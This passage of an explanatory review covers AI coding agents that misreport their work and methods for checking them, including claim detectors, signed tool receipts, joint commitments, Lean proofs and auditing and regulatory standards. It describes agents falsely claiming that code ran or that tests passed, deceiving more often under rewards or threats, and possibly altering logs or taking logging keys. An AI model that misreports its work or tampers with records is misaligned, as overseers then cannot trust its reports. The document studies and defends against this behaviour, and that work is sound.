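Tang and colleagues also found that this share had risen over time, which Yang and colleagues cite as evidence of a growing problem. This evidence is fairly weak because the overall rate of complaints fell over the same period, so misreporting could take up a larger share without becoming more frequent. The rise also wasn't statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at agents inside code editors and command-line agents. Misreporting makes up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents than about editor agents (26.66% compared with 20.36%),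 and command-line agents account for more of the later sessions, which could explain part of the trend.

### A detector that reads the log

Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, to find unfaithful claims automatically. It uses GPT-6 Astra and works in three steps:

1. It reads the report and the log of everything that happened beforehand, but not the user's later complaints.
2. It picks out the claims that can be checked and compares each with the log, looking for the kinds of mistake in the four categories.
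3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes its evidence.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same report and log with a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims.

They scored both methods with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims that the method caught):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

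FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98% on unfaithful claims, so its F1 was 88.91%. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.21%. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request. The difference is easier to understand as numbers of claims, which follow from the published rates:

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
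|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| One-line request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

The one-line request missed 40% of the unfaithful claims, which its respectable average hides because most claims are faithful and easy to pass.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the list loaded more only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector detected the false claim, but the one-line request did not. In another report, the agent claimed that an installation command had created a certain file. The annotators accepted this because the file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked that the file was there. The researchers count this as a false alarm, though a strict auditor might flag it too.

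The comparison doesn't show that the four categories caused the improvement, because the one-line request also didn't include an instruction to go through the report claim by claim. The researchers defined the categories, built the detector and produced the annotations used as the right answers, and they acknowledge that the annotations and the detector may share errors. It is also unclear how well the method would work on agents and projects outside SWE-chat.

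### Reports that admit failure

Whether a report claims completion may help readers judge its reliability before they check it against a log. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents and compared the builders' final reports with records of what the builders had done. In two of the benchmark's three groups of tasks, 61 runs ended with a report. Builders claimed completion in 40 of these reports, and the records contradicted nine of the 40. The other 21 reports admitted failure or partial completion, and the records contradicted none of them. If the nine contradicted reports had been scattered at random among the 61, the chance of all nine being among the claims of completion would be about 1.6%.

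Part of this is unsurprising, since there is less for the records to contradict when a builder claims less. Still, a reader can give some weight to an admission of failure, though 21 reports are too few to show that such admissions are always accurate. Any time for checking is better spent on the claims of success.

In four of the nine contradicted reports, the builder said its code worked, but the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Another builder, Qwen3.6, called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all its citations working. One round earlier, an automated judge had given the agent 5 out of 100 on both practice cases and found no matching citations.

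In a third group of tasks, 13 of the 33 agents that the builders delivered also overstated what they had done, reporting outcomes that their own logs or stored data contradicted.

Some of the products behind the 31 uncontradicted claims of completion may have been poor. Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as unsupported just because the product later failed on new cases, and most products did badly on those. On tasks that required building an agent from scratch, even the best builder averaged 19.1 points out of 100.

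A coding agent can describe its tests accurately and still be wrong about whether it has finished. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found 11 of 36 steps in which Codex CLI reported the task complete with all tests passing, although its code passed fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. The agent's own tests did pass. A rules file in the project conflicted with the task, and the agent followed the file and added a requirement that the task didn't include. The hidden tests were based on the task instead, which was Dhuri's own reading of how to resolve the conflict. The 11 steps came from only four projects, in which later steps built on earlier ones, so they aren't 11 independent mistakes.

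### Why agents overstate their work

Mistaken inference is the best-documented cause, because the logs often show where the agent's reasoning went wrong. In one SWE-chat session, a user reported that a database was missing some tables. The agent added instructions to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist. But the routine it used discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, so the same errors came back. The agent had made the edit it described but had only inferred the result. It could have found the mistake by starting the program.

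Lost context may also cause false reports. Transluce suggested that it contributed to o3's false claims, because the reasoning o3 had written for one answer was no longer in its input when the user asked a follow-up question. A model asked how it had found a prime number would then have no record of its method and might make up a plausible one. This could explain o3's later excuses better than it explains the original claim to have run code. Agents can also mix up versions of their work. In AgentSWE, GPT-5.5 reported improvements it had made in the fourth round of a task, but the evaluation software had kept the version from the third round, which scored higher and didn't include them.

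It's hard to tell how often lost context is the cause. Tang and colleagues identified it as a cause in 4.3% of all their episodes, but "cannot determine" made up about 48% of the causes they assigned to misreporting.

Training could also reward agents for seeming to have finished. If a judge reads the report and can't verify it, a confident claim of success may score higher than an honest account of what remains, much as people's approval can reward convincing wrong answers. Tang and colleagues propose this as one explanation for the trend in misreporting. The closest evidence Yang and colleagues cite is from Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent would see after each action. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge but didn't make the predictions more accurate. This shows that training can produce such behaviour,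 but not that it explains the reports in SWE-chat. Judges also vary in how easily they are persuaded. In another experiment Yang and colleagues cite, a fixed persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

Yang and colleagues suggest testing the idea by training agents with feedback on individual claims. They warn that an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could learn to report very little, and that one trained against an imperfect detector could learn to evade it. They would therefore score the work and the report separately, and mark down a report that hedges about work the agent did.

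### When a false report is deceptive

A report can be false for any of these reasons without the agent intending to deceive anyone. Calling it deceptive requires evidence that the agent had information contradicting its claim and made the claim anyway in pursuit of some goal. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

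In an informal post about o3-mini, Halstead and Westover note that a model may claim to have done something it can't do because of hallucination, a tendency to please the user, or deliberate deception. They argue that the reasoning trace often reveals deliberate deception. A trace in which the model plans to pretend is better evidence of deception than the final answer alone, but traces can leave out much of what affects an answer, so the lack of such a plan is only weak evidence against deception.

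Comparing an agent's actions with its claim to be done can also make an honest agent look dishonest. *Truthgate* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a four-billion-parameter model worked on programming tasks with contradictory tests, so no solution could pass them all. In one version, labeling runs by recorded actions alone would have marked nine as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and reported doing so. It never hid a failure in 36 runs across three versions. The result comes from one small model, but it shows that a reviewer has to read the whole report alongside the log.

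Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tried to isolate deception by making sure the agent had the relevant facts. For example, a tool might return an explicit message that a file doesn't exist, and the researchers would check whether the agent still claimed to have downloaded it. They wrote two versions of each of 1,532 tasks, a neutral one and one that added an inducement such as a reward, a threat, weak supervision or a conflicting demand. The averages below cover nine models.

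| Type of task | Deceptive in neutral version | Deceptive with inducement | Range across models with inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 9.8% | 51.3% | 27.1% to 80.6% |
| Programming | 9.7% | 37.3% | 10.7% to 68.1% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31.3% | 87.0% | 47.8% to 99.6% |

The increases are stronger evidence than the rates, because a model that misreads an error message should do so about equally often in both versions, where the facts and tools are the same. Good behaviour in the neutral version was also a poor guide to behaviour under inducement. On long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.1% in the neutral version to 99.6% under inducement.

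The rates don't measure how often agents deceive people in ordinary work, because the researchers wrote the inducements to bring out deception. Some inducements come close to instructions. In one, a department requires the agent to keep an earlier conclusion without reopening the review, despite evidence against it. An agent that complies may be following orders, but its report still misleads anyone who relies on it. Another model, Claude Fable 5, classified which responses were deceptive. Its classifications matched the combined judgement of human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100, but neither the model nor the annotators could observe intention directly.

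In the tool tasks, rewards produced the most deception for eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least for seven. Deception didn't rise steadily as inducements were added. When Xu and colleagues combined a reward with three other inducements, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and its outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suspect that several inducements together made the manipulation obvious. If so, an agent might be more likely to deceive when offered an ordinary bonus for finishing on time than when someone crudely tries to corrupt it.

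Someone deciding whether to accept a piece of work doesn't need to know why an agent's report was false, because the work is unfinished either way. The reason matters more to the people who have to prevent the next false report. An agent that drew a mistaken inference may correct itself when it sees the log, but an agent that conceals failures might also alter the log if it can write to it.

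## Logs and signed records of checks

A log is better evidence of what an agent did if the agent can't write to it. The surrounding software therefore writes the check log, which lists the checks a system ran. A receipt is a log entry for a single operation, with a cryptographic code for detecting forgery or later changes.

### Hashes, shared keys and signatures

The simplest way to protect a log is to record its hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is always 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A reviewer who receives a log's hash on Monday can hash the log again on Friday to check whether anyone has changed it.

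Someone checking a log against its hash needs a copy of the hash that nobody could have replaced. If the operator stores the hash next to the log, anyone who can edit the log can also compute a new hash and overwrite the old one.

A message authentication code prevents this with a secret key. HMAC, a common kind, hashes the key together with the record, then hashes the key together with the result:

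code = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ record))

Here H is the hash function, K₁ and K₂ are two variants of the same secret key, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code for an altered record. But verifying a code means computing it again with the same key, so anybody who can verify a code can also forge one. That is fine for an operator checking its own records. An outside reviewer without the key has to trust the operator's statement that the codes match. If the operator gives her the key, she can check the codes herself but can't prove to anyone else that the operator made them, because she could have made them too.

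In a public-key signature scheme, the operator signs a record with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the public key, but can't use that key to produce new signatures. A reviewer can therefore confirm without the operator's help that the operator signed this exact record.

An operator can still sign a false record, or alter a record and sign it again. Sending each day's hashes to an outside party would expose later alterations, but not entries that were false from the start.

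### From a tool call to a receipt

In March 2026, Basu, in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, described NabaOS, a system that makes a receipt for every tool call and compares the receipts with what the model writes. In his running example, a user wants to know about emails from Alice:

1. The model writes a request for an email search.
2. The surrounding software runs the search, which finds three emails.
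3. The software writes a receipt and computes its code with a key that the model never receives.
4. It gives the model the search results and the receipt's identifier, along with an instruction to label each claim in its answer and name the receipt behind it.
5. The model answers that Alice sent three emails and seems worried about the deadline.
6. The software looks up the receipt, verifies its code and compares the number in the answer with the number in the receipt.

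If the model had written "five emails", the number would not match the one in the receipt. If it had cited a search that never happened, the software would find no receipt with the cited identifier.

The receipt contains the identifier, the name of the tool, hashes of the input and the raw output, the number of results, a few facts from the output (such as the sender's name), the time, the duration and the code. That Alice is worried is the model's interpretation, and none of these fields can confirm or refute it. Basu therefore sorts claims into six types, adapted from the classification of sources of knowledge in the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy.

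| Type of claim | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a tool's output | Whether it matches the receipt |
| Inferred from a tool's output | Whether the facts behind the inference are in the receipt |
| Comparison or analogy | Whether the comparison is valid |
| Taken from an outside source | Whether the agent fetched that source |
| Nothing found | Whether the tool returned an empty result |
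| No evidence | Nothing; the software flags the claim |

The labels let a reader see which sentences are inferences, but not whether an inference is sound. For example, "Alice seems worried" passes the check if emails from Alice exist, even if all of them are cheerful.

There is also a gap in the printed design. According to the paper, changing the number of results would make a receipt's code invalid, but the formula for the code leaves that number out:

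code = HMAC(identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash, time; secret key)

The formula also omits the extracted facts and the duration. If the software follows it, somebody with access to the stored receipts could change three emails to five and the code would still be valid. A verifier could detect the change by recounting the raw output, whose hash the code does cover, provided the operator kept that output. The omission matters because NabaOS compares answers with those unprotected fields, but the error may be only in the paper and not in the software.

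Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 answers in four languages and inserted an error into 1,200 of them. It detected 94.2% of invented tool references, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It did worst on invented sources, at 78.4%, because it has to fetch web pages to check them. The receipts themselves added less than 15 milliseconds per answer.

These rates come from planted errors, and real ones may be harder to catch. Basu planted invented tool calls by inserting identifiers that matched no receipt. But a model that only writes "I recomputed this figure" gives no identifier to look up. The software would instead have to detect that the run contains no calculator receipt, which is possible because the software issues a receipt for every call.

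Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error average about 87%, even though each kind had the same number of cases. And it's odd that almost 6% of the invented tool calls went undetected, since looking up an identifier that doesn't exist should always fail.

Even if the overall figures are right, many of NabaOS's alarms would be false where errors are rare, because it flagged 4% of the correct answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained an error, NabaOS would catch about 45 of them at the published rates and also flag 38 of the 950 correct ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

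### When two valid records don't belong together

A tool-call receipt and a citation can each be valid but misleading when paired. Suppose a system reads document A on Monday, when the document lists 2024 revenue as 480 million, and answers that revenue has grown 12.5% since 2024. The company then restates the 2024 figure as 500 million. On Tuesday the system reads the new version and answers 8%. If someone attaches Monday's sentence and citation to Tuesday's log, the quotation is accurate for the version it came from, and the log is a complete record of a run that opened A. Separate checks of the citation and the log could both pass, even though the logged run produced a different answer.

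Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, published in October, address this by binding the records together. Their software first hashes the ordered list of everything that happened up to and including the answer. For each claim, it then records:

- where in the logged answer the claim appears, down to the first and last character, and a hash of the claim;
- the passage that the claim relies on, with its position, its exact wording and a hash;
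- the identity of the run, the version of the source and whether the agent had permission to read it.

A final hash, called the joint commitment, covers all of this. Leaving out a fixed label at the front, it is

commitment = SHA-256(run hash ‖ claim hash ‖ claim position ‖ evidence hash ‖ version hash)

where the last item also identifies the run. To verify a receipt, software recomputes every part from the stored records. If it tries Monday's receipt with Tuesday's log, the run hash is different, so the commitment doesn't match. It also looks for Monday's sentence at the recorded position in Tuesday's answer and finds other text there.

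To test this, the researchers took valid receipts and swapped one part at a time, in ten different ways, 128 times each. The software detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions. They gave simpler methods some of the same swaps:

| Method | Claim replaced | Evidence replaced | Receipt from another run | Different source version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 10.9% | 71.1% | 2.3% | 64.1% |
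| Log only | 3.1% | 1.6% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Citation and separate log | 18.0% | 73.4% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Citation and log with the same run number | 22.7% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Joint commitment | 99.2% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |

A shared run number catches most receipts from another run. It does little to catch replaced claims, because one run can produce many sentences and the number doesn't identify which sentence goes with which evidence.

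Hu and colleagues chose swaps that break exactly the links their method records, so the high score is unsurprising. The five misses are more surprising, because changing any input should change the hash. The attacker in these tests also changed only one thing. The commitment is a hash without a key, so an attacker who could replace the receipt, the log and the record of versions together could compute a matching commitment. Signing the commitment or keeping a copy elsewhere would prevent this.

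### Trusting the recorder

Both systems depend on the software that writes the record. Hu and colleagues' software computes the hashes after the answer is complete, and they explicitly assume that the programs running the agent and logging its actions worked correctly until then. If the logger had entered a search that never took place, the commitment would protect the false entry just as it protects a true one. Basu calls his receipts "unforgeable", which is fair as far as the model is concerned, because it doesn't have the key, but the operator has the key and could forge a receipt.

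An agent with broad access to a computer may also be able to reach the logging software. If it can run commands under the same account as that software, it may find the secret key in a settings file. Keeping the key on another machine would be a sensible precaution.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates how much a system like this depends on other parts being trustworthy. Before using a tool, an agent must fill in a form stating its purpose, the records it will touch and the risk. A server compares the form with information it holds independently and refuses the action if the two conflict. The agent's stated reasons can lead to stricter handling but never to extra permissions. The design blocked all 96 serious contradictions that Zhu and Wang wrote to test it. It still relies on correct user identities, rules, clocks and server code, and its guarantees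 do not cover colluding administrators.

Adding a second party reduces the need to trust a single operator. If the company behind a calculator signed each result with its own private key, the agent's operator couldn't fabricate a signed result. Hu and colleagues suggest signed logs that allow only additions, or hardware that certifies which software it is running, but tested neither.

### A valid receipt for the wrong year

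Suppose document A also gives revenue of 432 million for 2023. Someone asks how much revenue grew in 2025, and the agent sends the calculator (540 − 432) / 432, which returns 0.25. The agent answers, "Revenue grew 25% in 2025 [A]. I recomputed this figure."

The calculation ran, the receipt is valid, and the number in the answer matches the number in the receipt. A joint commitment would also tie the sentence to this run and to the right version of A. But the answer is still wrong, because 25% is the growth over two years. The agent should have started from the 2024 figure of 480 million, which gives 12.5%.

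It helps to separate four properties here: whether the record is intact, whether the check ran, whether the check was relevant to the statement, and whether the statement is true. Each can fail when the others hold, or nearly so:

| What happened | Record intact | Check ran | Check relevant | Statement true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calculator used 2023 revenue, and the answer was 25% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
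| The calculator used the right figures, but somebody later changed the time in the receipt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The operator made a receipt for a correct calculation that never ran | Yes | No | Nothing to judge | Yes |
| The calculator used the right figures, but A misprints the 2025 revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A valid code is evidence for the first property. The second property also depends on the recorder. To judge relevance, a person has to compare the calculator's input with the question. To judge the last property, she may also have to look beyond A.

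The wrong year could be hard to find from a NabaOS receipt alone, because the receipt contains a hash of the input instead of the input. A reviewer would have to guess the mistake, hash "(540 − 432) / 432" in the right format, and see whether the hashes matched. If the operator kept the input, she could read it instead.

Hu and colleagues tested what happens when a receipt is well formed but its evidence doesn't support the claim. They started with 16 valid receipts and changed each in ten ways. The software rejected all 144 receipts with a structural fault, such as an altered quotation. It accepted all 16 deliberately misleading claims, because it counted a claim as supported if the source contained at least half of the claim's words. If a source says "Revenue grew 12.5% in 2025", the claim "Revenue fell 12.5% in 2025" passes because the source contains four of its five words.

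The researchers expected this and deliberately report integrity and support separately. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged, a valid receipt was almost useless as a sign of support. The published rates imply that 192 of the claims were unsupported and that 180 of those had valid receipts.

A stricter rule let through only 14 of the 192. Among other things, it requires every number in a claim to appear in the source. That would stop many invented figures, but it would also reject the correct 12.5%, which doesn't appear in document A.

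### Opinions, tests and recomputation

A receipt can record any kind of check, but some checks are much stronger than others. The weakest in common use is a second model's opinion. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, a language model acting as judge accepted 23 of the 192 unsupported claims (12%), which was better than counting words but worse than their fixed rule. A receipt for the judge's verdict would prove only that the judge gave it. Two models may also make the same mistake, particularly if they were trained on similar data.

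When models disagree, a reader has to decide which one to believe. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes showing ChatGPT a result from another OpenAI model. ChatGPT called it "a serious hallucination". The verdict may be right, but without a specific error to look up, an expert has little to check.

Software tests are stronger because a program either produces the expected output or it doesn't. But somebody has to choose the inputs and the expected outputs. The inputs may leave out a case such as falling revenue, and the expected outputs may be wrong or too narrow. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses tests to check whether models have solved real programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% (about 82) had faulty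 tests that rejected correct solutions, though the rate across the whole collection may be lower. For the problems with faulty tests, an accurate log of a failed test could lead a reader to think a correct solution was wrong.

Exact recomputation leaves less room for argument, because anyone can divide 108 by 432 and get 0.25, and no judge has to decide whether that is close enough. When an agent works outside Basu's system and leaves no receipts, the software reruns the agent's calculations and compares the results. This only works for steps that always give the same output, and many statements involve no such step. For example, no calculation on the revenue figures would show that new shops caused the growth.

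As with the misread figure earlier, recomputing from the wrong year's revenue would give 25% again. A better check would start with the question and have someone choose the figures from document A without seeing which ones the agent chose.

Recomputing a result and rechecking its record are also easy to confuse. Hu and colleagues' system can do both. Reloading the stored record and verifying its hashes takes 1.31 milliseconds, and redoing the whole task takes 16.88 seconds. An operator that advertises "replay" may mean only the hash check, which shows that nobody has altered the record but doesn't repeat the work.

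### Machine-checked proofs

Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof can cover every case. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program verifies every step. If the program accepts the proof, the statement follows from its stated assumptions. This is true no matter who wrote the proof, so a reader can rely on one from a model she doesn't trust.

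Records of checks have become important because models now produce mathematics faster than people can read it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI included Lean proofs for many results and warned that some of the others could contain errors. In late November, the repository's figure for the share of main results with Lean proofs was about 42%, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

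OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, who thinks OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof.

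Lean would catch a wrong sign in a proof, but it can't determine whether the formal statement means what the author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small the difference can be, using a standard theorem about continuous functions. Roughly, the theorem is that some point on the curve is at least as high as every other point. If a translator reverses the two conditions, the statement becomes that for every point, some point is at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name might think Lean had verified something important. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of the formal statements that a leading system produced from graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals.

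Other mistakes come from the formal language. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another never gives a result below zero, so 480 − 540 is 0. If somebody used them to define revenue growth, a company whose revenue fell from 540 million to 480 million would have zero growth, and Lean would accept a proof that growth is never negative. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems written in Lean, attributes 103 (about 35%) of its known mistranslations to misunderstandings of how Lean represents numbers and operations.

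A model asked for a proof that Lean accepts may change the statement to make it easier to prove. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs its model not to weaken assumptions or conclusions, and to leave a proof unfinished if it can't prove the real statement. Lean has a keyword for such gaps, "sorry", so a reviewer can easily find what is missing. This makes an unfinished proof of the right statement more useful to her than a finished proof of the wrong one.

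Programs have the same problem, because before anyone can prove that a program is correct, they have to write down what "correct" means. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers had to revise the formal specification many times to make it match the behaviour they wanted.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even if the formal theorem is the intended one, Lean may have verified a different argument from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They then had ChatGPT translate this proof into Lean. ChatGPT used the correct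 factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the user's written proof was wrong. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the written proof would learn a false factorisation. The Lean proof resembles a citation that supports a statement but wasn't its source.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a much larger proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion, and published a paper along with a Lean proof. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different argument. The researchers found another step where both the bound and the argument differ.

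When the researchers used a ChatGPT model to look for discrepancies, it identified the missing derivative and cited the equation and the relevant lines of code, so they could trace the difference themselves. This is more useful than a bare verdict because people can confirm it without trusting the model.

They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Two proofs would support the theorem, but mathematicians also want to reuse the steps in a proof, and for now they have to check the paper's steps themselves.

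Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general procedure can guarantee faithful translation into a formal language, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns procedures that must work for every text, so experts may still be able to establish that a particular translation is faithful. Similarly, no general method can predict whether every program will stop, but people can see that some simple programs will.

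A Lean proof still saves a great deal of work for a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. She can read the formal statement, its definitions and any added assumptions instead of hundreds of pages of argument. She can also test the statement on simple cases. For example, a fall in revenue from 540 million to 480 million would show the error in the definition of growth that never goes below zero.

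### Proving that a model ran correctly

Cryptographers have also developed ways to prove how a model was run. A zero-knowledge proof can convince an outsider that a computation followed the stated steps without revealing its private inputs. For a language model, it can show that a particular model produced a particular output while the developer keeps the weights secret. Unlike a receipt with a shared key, it doesn't require the outsider to trust the operator about that computation. An outsider could therefore detect an operator that charged for an expensive model but used a cheaper one.

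The proof establishes that the many multiplications and additions involved in running the model were done correctly, but it would not show that the output is true. If the model's weights lead it to write that revenue grew 25%, the proof will confirm only that a faithful run produced that figure. Basu raises this objection and also objects that the method is slow. He describes one system, zkLLM, as thousands of times slower than running the model normally, and another, zkAgent, as needing minutes per question.

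Basu is promoting a competing method, and his comparison makes it look slightly better than it is. He writes that receipts prove that claims are "grounded", but this is true only if the operator's software recorded the tool calls accurately. He also suggests that a system could use both methods. In the wrong-year example, an outsider would then have strong evidence of which model wrote the answer and a receipt for the division behind it, but would still have to open document A to see that 432 million was the revenue for 2023.

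## What a reviewer who was not present needs

A reviewer may start work months after a system wrote its answer, when the source has changed and the people who ran the system have moved to other work. Auditors have dealt with this problem for decades, and newer rules in medicine and European law address parts of it.

### The auditor's test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires auditors of American public companies to record enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

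An appendix to PCAOB's *AS 1215* explains where the test came from. Government auditors had long reviewed audits they took no part in, and their standard already contained a similar test, which the Board adapted in 2004 because its inspectors would be in the same position. Some commenters thought that only a partner with years of experience could follow all the work in an audit, but the Board required only that the reviewer have a reasonable understanding of auditing and have studied the company's industry. A record of the revenue calculation should likewise be written for someone who can read an annual report, without explaining what revenue is.

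Several of the standard's rules would also be useful for AI systems:

- The records must include significant information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusion.
- When auditors inspect documents, they must identify which ones. For a sample of invoices, they might record that they started with number 452 and took every 40th.
- Once the final set of records is complete, nobody may delete anything. People may add to it if they give the date, their name and the reason.
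- If the records don't show that a procedure took place, somebody's spoken explanation is not enough to prove that it did.

The Board originally proposed a stricter rule, a presumption that undocumented work had not been done. Objectors worried about how courts would use the presumption and argued that nobody could rebut it without oral explanations. The Board dropped the presumption but still requires persuasive evidence beyond the auditor's word. It also advises against treating a signed-off checklist as the only proof that a procedure took place.

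A model's statement "I recomputed this figure" is weaker than a person's signature on a checklist, because the person can at least be held responsible for what they signed. If an auditor relied on a model's figure of 12.5%, her records would still have to satisfy a reviewer who was not present.

### A clinician who can disagree

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device rules. The software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that it be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), which gives the US Food and Drug Administration's current interpretation, is non-binding guidance. The agency regulates a product that fails the criterion as a device, but failing doesn't make the product illegal.

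The guidance recommends that developers identify the patient information their software uses and describe the software's method, data and validation studies in plain language. The output should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected patient data. This applies even if the software is complex or proprietary.

Two example programs in the guidance are almost a controlled comparison. Both, one for cancer and one for depression, search a database of clinical studies using a patient's diagnosis and demographic details, then list approved treatments in order of priority. The cancer program identifies the full reports of the studies, summarises how strong each study is, and shows which ones best match the patient. The depression program fails the criterion because it doesn't make the full reports available or identify the best matches.

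The depression program's ranking could be just as good, but a doctor would have trouble finding a reason to disagree with it. With the cancer program, she might notice that the closest study included nobody as old as her patient.

In another example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer discloses that it learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites, but the program fails because doctors can't see how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

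A reviewer also needs time. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its basis. A stroke alarm would therefore fail the criterion even with excellent documentation.

The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do. It doesn't require evidence that doctors actually review the basis, and experiments with citations suggest that many readers won't look at the evidence unless it is easy to get to.

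### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for logs and explanations. Articles 12 and 13 apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not require the log to be understandable to the person being identified.

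Article 13 of the Act requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions, including, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask for an explanation if the deployer based it on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, but not critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

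Most of this is not yet in force. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. Its recitals cite delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for changing the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the postponement of the high-risk obligations the most consequential change. Articles 12 and 13 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, 12 months later than planned.

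Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original start date is 2 August 2026. Postponing the high-risk obligations doesn't by itself postpone the right it grants, but that right applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this right involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. She asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

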